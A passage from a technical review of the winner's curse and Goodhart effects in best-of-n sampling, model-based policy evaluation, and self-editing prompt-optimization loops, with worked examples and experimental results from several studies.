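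The rise and fall appeared in some runs with correct labels, but it was more pronounced with wrong labels and with less training data. In other runs the true reward fell from the start, so the best choice was to pick an answer at random. In a few, the true reward fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large n. A developer therefore cannot assume that a proxy will produce the textbook curve. The researchers also report that hedging helped on MMLU-Pro and GPQA, two sets of difficult exam questions, with reward models of up to 8 billion parameters.

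Neither the toy example nor the Reddit experiment contains any noise. In both, the true reward is an exact function of the proxy score, and it falls at the highest proxy scores because the researchers defined it that way. In the taxonomy's terms, this is extremal Goodhart. The trained proxies are closer to the classical case, since random labelling errors made the decline worse. But once training is over, the proxy will make the same mistake about the same answer every time.

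A decline can also occur when scores are normally distributed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) models best-of-n on problems with checkable answers as a competition between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one, and finds that reward hacking can occur if the incorrect answers' scores vary widely. Suppose correct answers have an average score of 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and incorrect ones an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 2. With five of each, the best correct answer scores 3.16 on average and the best incorrect one 2.33. With 500 of each, the averages are 5.04 and 6.07, and an incorrect answer is usually selected. The noise is random, but it is larger for incorrect answers, so it is not independent of the true value.

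The same work proposes a warning sign for excessive sampling that uses only the proxy scores, whereas HedgeTune needs true scores. The warning sign is designed for problems where the scores separate correct from incorrect answers, and its reliability on other problems is an open question.

### An overestimate that survives sample splitting

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, keep the classical meaning of "winner's curse", an overestimate of what the chosen option will deliver, but extend the term to cases where the cause is a systematically wrong model rather than noise. For the version caused by noise, they cite Harrison and March, and Smith and Winkler.

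Some research fits a model to past data, uses the model to find better decisions, and then uses a model again to estimate the improvement. A survey of ten years of the journal *Management Science* found 55 papers of this type. All but two relied on a model to estimate the improvement, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the decisions.

A common defence is sample splitting, in which researchers fit one model to choose decisions and another, on separate data, to evaluate them. Van Hasselt's double estimator relies on the same argument. Bastani and colleagues show when it fails by writing the evaluation model's prediction as the true expected outcome plus a residual. The bias in the reported improvement is the average residual over the decisions the policy makes. If the residual is pure noise, it averages zero for every possible decision, and splitting removes the bias. If models fitted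 on separate data share the same error, the residual does not average zero, and splitting does not remove the bias.

They illustrate this with a single variable, a treatment level t between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to its maximum at a level t₀ just below 1, then drops in a straight line back to 0 at t = 1. The past data are perfect, with unlimited observations spread evenly over all treatment levels and no noise in the outcomes. The analyst fits a straight line through the origin by least squares, which has a slope of

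average of (t × outcome) / average of t² = (1 + t₀)/2 × maximum outcome

If t₀ is 0.99 and the maximum is 100, the slope is 99.5. The line fits very well, with a typical error of about 5.8 over the whole range. But the line keeps rising up to t = 1, so the analyst chooses t = 1, expects 99.5 and gets 0. Splitting the data makes no difference, because each half gives the same line.

This example becomes best-of-n sampling if the analyst draws n treatment levels at random and takes the one with the highest prediction. Its predicted outcome then averages 99.5 × n/(n + 1), and its true outcome averages 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)/(0.01 × (n + 1)).

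| Levels drawn | Predicted outcome | True outcome | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| 14 | 92.9 | 87.5 | 5.4 |
| 100 | 98.5 | 62.8 | 35.7 |
| 1,000 | 99.4 | 10.0 | 89.4 |

The true outcome peaks at 14 draws and then falls sharply. A single flaw in the model therefore causes both the overestimate that Bastani and colleagues call the winner's curse and the decline that Khalaf and colleagues give the same name.

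A flexible model would fit this curve correctly, but Bastani and colleagues give a second example in which a model of the right form still makes misleading predictions. A person's outcome is b times some characteristic x, plus noise, wherever an agency sends them. In the past data, almost everyone went to place B, so the data cannot show whether x matters everywhere or only in B. Ridge regression, a common method that penalises large coefficients, divides the effect evenly between the two explanations. The model then predicts that people with negative x will do better in place A, where x appears to matter only half as much. If x is standard normal, the model predicts an average gain of about 0.2b from sending them there, but the true gain is zero. Few people in the data went to A, so the error hardly affects the model's measured accuracy. Splitting the data does not reveal the error either,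 because ridge regression divides the effect in nearly the same way in each sample.

They also simulated the placement of refugees in 43 American locations. They set the chances of employment so that no assignment could raise the overall rate, but model-based evaluation still showed gains of around 60%. Published studies of refugee placement had reported gains of 22% to 75%. Real gains may still exist, and one of the research teams has since produced estimates that do not depend on a model. These use only the people the agency happened to send where the new policy would have sent them, and give more weight to those whose placement was less likely. The estimates are unbiased if the placement probabilities are known, but they are imprecise because few people qualify with 43 locations.

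### One name for noise and misspecification

One argument for using the name more broadly is that in every case someone searches for a high score and finds, among other things, places where the score is too high. Someone who doesn't know in which direction a model is wrong can also treat its systematic errors as random draws, which is how Yudkowsky combined the two problems in "Goodhart's curse". The name is also a useful reminder that the winner's own score is poor evidence of its quality. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses it in this classical sense, for the optimistic results people get when they tune a language model's set-up and then report the winning configuration's score. In its experiments, this optimism could change which system someone would deploy.

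But Smith and Winkler's guarantee that the expected overestimate is never negative does not apply here, because a misspecified model can err in either direction. If the true outcome in the one-variable example were 100t², the fitted line would have a slope of 75. The analyst would again choose t = 1, which is now the best level, and would expect 75 but get 100.

Calling a decline in true value a winner's curse causes more confusion. None of the three definitions collected in *Valuing Winners* describes such a decline, and a developer who takes the curse as a reason to select less can end up with a lower true value. In the best-of-100 example, cutting n to 10 lowers the winner's expected true value from 1.77 to 1.09. A developer using HedgeTune would avoid this mistake, because it works from measured true scores and would find no peak in them as n grows.

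The two kinds of error also need different remedies. More data or a second, independent score helps with noise, but not with a mistake that every model of the same type makes. To measure each, a developer could train a second reward model on new comparisons, put both models' scores on the same scale as human ratings, and have the second model rescore the winners. The average drop from the first score to the second comes from errors that changed with the training data. Any remaining gap between the second score and new human ratings of the same answers comes from errors that the two models share.

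## The winner's curse in systems that edit their own prompts

Best-of-n selects once, but some systems built on language models select repeatedly. They rewrite their own instructions, score each new version on a small set of questions, and keep it if it beats the current one, so each choice becomes the starting point for the next. Hu and Tang studied these loops as repeated selection under noise. They cite Smith and Winkler, Harrison and March, and Efron for the statistics, along with work on the winner's curse in website experiments. They use "regressional Goodhart" only for one special case.

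### How much of a measured lead is real

In each round of the loop, a model receives the current instruction (the *incumbent*), a description of the task and four questions it got wrong. The model writes four new versions of the instruction, and the loop scores them on the same n questions as the incumbent. A version's measured gain is its score minus the incumbent's. Under *greedy acceptance*, the usual rule, the highest-scoring version replaces the incumbent if its measured gain is positive.

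The measured gain from a rewrite depends only on the questions that the model answers correctly with one instruction and incorrectly with the other. If a rewrite changes the result on 20% of questions, with wins and losses roughly balanced, the measured gain has a standard deviation of √(0.2/n), where n is the number of questions. This is about 11 percentage points with 16 questions and 2.8 with 256.

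Part of this error comes from the incumbent's own score, so all the rewrites share it and it does not affect which one comes first. Hu and Tang therefore use only the errors that differ between rewrites, which made up 44% to 60% of the variance in their experiments. If those errors have standard deviation e and the true effects of the rewrites have standard deviation s, the shrinkage factor is b = s²/(s² + e²), and the best of K rewrites has an expected overestimate of

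(1 − b) × √(s² + e²) × M_K

where M_K is the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, or 1.03 for K = 4. With a true spread of 2 points and noise of 5 points, the measured gains have a spread of 5.39 points and b is 0.14. The winner then measures about 5.5 points above the average rewrite. About 0.8 points of this lead are real and 4.8 are luck.

The breeder's equation splits the parents' lead in the same way, with heritability in place of b. But a cow that gave a lot of milk because of good pasture does not pass the pasture on to her calves, while an instruction keeps the part of its score that came from luck for as long as the loop scores it on the same questions.

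### When every accepted change does harm

A rewrite can beat the others and still be worse than the incumbent. If the average rewrite in this example is 1 point worse than the incumbent, the winner is about 0.2 points worse.

In Hu and Tang's special case, all rewrites are equally harmful. Suppose each is 1 point worse than the incumbent, their measurement errors are independent with a standard deviation of 5 points, and every round uses new questions. The best-scoring of four rewrites will outscore the incumbent 89% of the time. An accepted change appears to gain 4.9 points on average but actually lowers accuracy by 1 point, so after 20 rounds accuracy has fallen by about 18 points. With sixteen times as many questions, the standard deviation drops to 1.25 points, but the loop still accepts a change in 61% of rounds and loses about 12 points.

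Hu and Tang call this regressional Goodhart, citing Manheim and Garrabrant, and compare it to the spread of slightly harmful mutations in population genetics. Choosing among more rewrites makes the loss worse, since a loop that wrote only one per round would accept it just 42% of the time. Adding options doesn't cause this harm in the normal model, but here the current prompt is better than every rewrite, so each extra rewrite is another worse option that might score well by luck.

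The Bayesian remedy is to take account of how good rewrites usually are. If their true effects average μ and all errors are independent, the best rewrite is worth accepting only if its measured gain exceeds

−μ × e²/s²

With μ = −1, s = 2 and e = 5, this threshold is 6.25 points. On average, greedy acceptance would lose 0.12 points per round, while this rule would gain 0.11. If all rewrites are equally harmful, s is zero and the threshold is infinite, so the loop should accept none of them.

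### The pre-registered experiment

Hu and Tang tested loops on three tasks: sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and school mathematics (GSM8K). Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters wrote the instructions and followed them. The instructions started as a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." The loop reused the same selection questions in every round, as most such systems do. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 held-out questions.

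After exploratory runs, they wrote down their hypotheses and tests, then started new runs with new held-out questions. The examples of mistakes now came from a separate pool, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring. The table gives the results of greedy acceptance, in points, averaged over eight runs.

| Model and task | Final score minus held-out accuracy, 16 questions | The same, 256 questions | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions |
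|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). A larger selection set also led to better instructions on TREC but did not clearly improve them on GSM8K. In the exploratory runs, small selection sets had seemed to lower true accuracy on Banking77. The new runs did not confirm this, so they provide little evidence that the drift case describes real loops.

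Rewrites were usually harmful, however. In runs where Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on the held-out questions, the first rewrite often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later ones improved on the incumbent. To check the shrinkage formula, they split the held-out questions from these runs into two parts, picked each round's best rewrite on one part, and measured its lead on the other. When they used 16 questions to pick, 1% to 51% of the lead carried over to the other part, depending on the setting. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 questions, the normal model's predicted fraction was off by 0.064 on average. Using the observed distribution of effects instead of a normal one reduced the error to 0.034. The predictions used data from the same runs, so this tests the formula's form more than its ability to forecast.

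A harder test used estimates of μ and s from earlier pilot runs to predict the overestimate for changes accepted in the first round of the pre-registered runs. With 16 questions, the average prediction was 9.0 points and the observed average was 9.1, but the errors in individual settings were large. For the smaller model on TREC, the prediction was 5.9 points and the observed figure was 1.9. On Banking77, the prediction was 7.0 and the observed figure was 12.9.

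### Acceptance rules that did not help

If the formula works, a loop that uses it to decide which changes to accept should do better. Hu and Tang compared two acceptance rules with greedy acceptance. The Bayesian rule took its prior from pilot runs and accepted the best rewrite only if its expected true gain and its measured gain were both positive. *Select-then-confirm* picked the best rewrite on half of the selection questions and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. This second rule applies van Hasselt's separation of choosing from evaluating to the decision to accept.

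Neither rule improved whole runs. The table shows each rule's held-out gain minus that of greedy acceptance, in points, with 16 selection questions.

| Model and task | Bayesian rule | Select-then-confirm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | −1.3 | +2.1 |
| 7B, TREC | −2.5 | −6.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | +1.1 | −1.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | −5.7 | −0.4 |
| All runs | −2.1 | −1.6 |

The two largest losses are statistically significant, but the overall averages are not. For the Bayesian rule, the 95% interval runs from −4.3 to 0.1, so a substantial average benefit in these settings is unlikely. The large loss on GSM8K may be partly due to a poor prior, which came from a single pilot run.

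The same Bayesian approach had worked on individual decisions. When Hu and Tang replayed rounds from the exploratory runs with fresh questions for each decision, greedy acceptance with 16 questions lost 0.47 points per decision on average. In the settings where they could compare the two, the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better because it accepted a change in only 8% of decisions, against 44% for greedy acceptance. It was no better at separating good changes from bad, since about 59% of the changes it accepted were harmful, against 58% for greedy acceptance.

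Caution helps when a loop would otherwise accept many harmful changes, but it also means missing real improvements. A conventional significance test accepted only three changes in 16 runs on TREC with 16 questions. Its final gains were lower than those from greedy acceptance, by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one.

*PACE* (Shawn, 2026) had reported better results for a cautious rule based on betting. The rule starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half of its wealth on each question where the current and new instructions differ. Wealth grows by half if the new instruction is right and halves if it is wrong, and the loop accepts the new instruction once wealth reaches 20. If the new instruction is no better, it is accepted at most 5% of the time. Acceptance takes at least eight wins, because seven straight wins raise wealth to only 1.5⁷, or about 17.1.

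Shawn planted a harmful instruction in the starting prompt so that removing it would greatly improve accuracy. The betting rule accepted this one change, while 30% to 42% of the changes that greedy acceptance made brought no improvement. Both rules gained 57 points with the 1.5B model. With a milder handicap, the betting rule gained 14 points and greedy acceptance 18. A strict test therefore loses little accuracy when the available improvement is very large, but it can reject smaller improvements. When no real improvement was available, greedy acceptance lowered the weakest model's accuracy by 4.9 points in Shawn's experiments. Hu and Tang saw a comparable decline in their exploratory runs but not in their pre-registered ones.

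### How reusing the questions changes the problem

The classical results assume that each choice uses a fresh measurement. When a loop reuses its questions, the current prompt was already selected for its score on them, so the error in that score is no longer zero on average. The error in a rewrite's measured gain is the rewrite's error minus the current prompt's.

In the later rounds of the pre-registered runs with 16 questions, the incumbent's score was inflated by an average of 13.6 points, or about two lucky answers. A rewrite whose score was not inflated would have to be truly 13.6 points better to tie. Hu and Tang call this *lock-in*. The inflated score already acts as a threshold under greedy acceptance, which may explain why adding a stricter rule did not help. Lock-in may also make the loop keep a lucky instruction and reject better ones.

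The pattern of overestimates fits this explanation. In runs with 16 questions, the average overestimate for changes accepted against an already selected incumbent was 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 under the fresh-question model. But each overestimate adds to the incumbent's inflation, and the 69 changes accepted in 32 such runs added about 14 points per run. The evidence for lock-in is indirect, because Hu and Tang did not isolate its effect and rewrites may share some of the incumbent's luck.

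Using new questions in every round removes the inherited error, but it also removes the threshold. In one small exploratory test on TREC, with 64 questions and three runs of each kind, a loop with fresh questions accepted 33 changes, compared with 16 when it reused the questions. Its final gain was 14.4 points, compared with 21.3 with reused questions. The drift case predicts a difference in this direction, but the fresh-question runs also produced fewer valid rewrites per round.

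Reuse causes a second problem, because earlier scores influence which rewrites the loop considers later. Statisticians call this *adaptive data analysis*. *VERSE* (2026), which describes another self-editing system, explains that the possible bias depends on how much the feedback reveals. Once the random seeds are fixed, a loop has no more possible final instructions than possible feedback histories. In Hu and Tang's pre-registered greedy runs, the loop accepted one of four rewrites or none in each round, so there were 5²⁰ possible histories over 20 rounds. With 256 questions, the standard bound on the largest of that many errors allows an expected overestimate of up to 25 points, but the observed averages were 1 to 5. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) likewise notes that heavily reused benchmarks often remain useful for longer than worst-case theory suggests.

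Some newer evidence suggests that correcting for reuse can help. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) describes a rule that requires stronger evidence for a change when it is tested on questions the loop has already used. The rule also limits the expected share of accepted changes that do unacceptable harm over the whole run. On two question-answering tasks and one coding task, an average of 2.8% of the changes it accepted were no better than the incumbent, compared with 45.6% under greedy acceptance. It also had the highest average final gain of the rules compared, at 24.8 points.

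These results are evidence against the general claim that statistical rules cannot improve whole runs. But the rule also adjusts the evidence required for each change based on how promising a language model judges it to be, so the higher gains may not come from the correction for reuse. The rule's guarantee assumes that reuse inflates the scores of bad changes by no more than an amount the user sets, and the reused scores alone cannot confirm that assumption.

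### Results for GEPA and MIPROv2

Hu and Tang also tested two published prompt optimizers. GEPA keeps a pool of instructions, has a model revise them after reading about the mistakes they led to, and returns the one with the best validation score. MIPROv2 writes a fixed set of instructions first, then uses earlier scores to decide which to test next. The task model was the newer Qwen3.5-4B, and a 27-billion-parameter model wrote the instructions. They also ran their own greedy loop with Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an instruction that already worked well. The table compares the gain on the selection questions with the held-out gain, in points.

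| Method and task | Reported gain, 16 questions | Held-out gain, 16 questions | Reported gain, 256 questions | Held-out gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Greedy loop, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Greedy loop, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |

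With 16 questions, GEPA's validation scores overstated its gains by 26.5 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77. Yet its instructions were not clearly worse than those it found with 256 questions. Both versions were limited to the same total number of scored answers, so the version with 16 questions could try about ten times as many instructions. MIPROv2 had nearly the same instructions to choose from in both cases, and using 256 questions doubled its real gain on TREC.

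The formula captured how GEPA's overestimate changed with the number of questions, but large overestimates were 1.1 to 1.9 times the predicted size. Hu and Tang point out that the gains claimed in GEPA's own paper, *GEPA* (2025), come from separate test sets, so these results do not cast doubt on those gains.

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, found a similar problem with SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice for a model. With 50 selection questions and 20 candidate edits, its mathematics score rose by 6.0 points on the selection questions but by only 0.4 on new ones. If all 20 candidates were equally good and had independent normal errors of the observed size, the best would appear to gain about 6.3 points, so chance alone could account for the whole gain. In another case, GEPA gained 6.0 points on validation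 questions, well above what chance would typically produce with three candidates, and most of that gain carried over to new questions.

The loss is sometimes smaller. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 edited prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions, so about two-thirds of the gain carried over.

### Measuring progress with fresh questions

Hu and Tang tried to correct the reported gain after a run by shrinking each accepted rewrite's lead over the other rewrites. In 151 runs with 16 selection questions, this reduced the average overestimate from 10.8 points to 0.7. But it corrected too much on TREC and too little on the other tasks, so average errors in individual settings ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points. Shrinkage within a round cannot remove luck that has built up in the incumbent's score over many rounds.

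A small set of questions kept out of selection works better. Scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 such questions takes 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the loop uses for selection. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the average true gain was only 6.2 points, so a single run's estimate remained imprecise. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take several hundred questions.

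*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* develops this idea for reports on tuned systems. After the search ends, its method repeatedly splits a separate pool of questions in two, uses one part to weight the shortlisted prompts, and scores them on the other. On university-level mathematics and law questions, the highest score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value. Some of that difference arises because the reference spreads its weight over several good prompts instead of taking only the best one.
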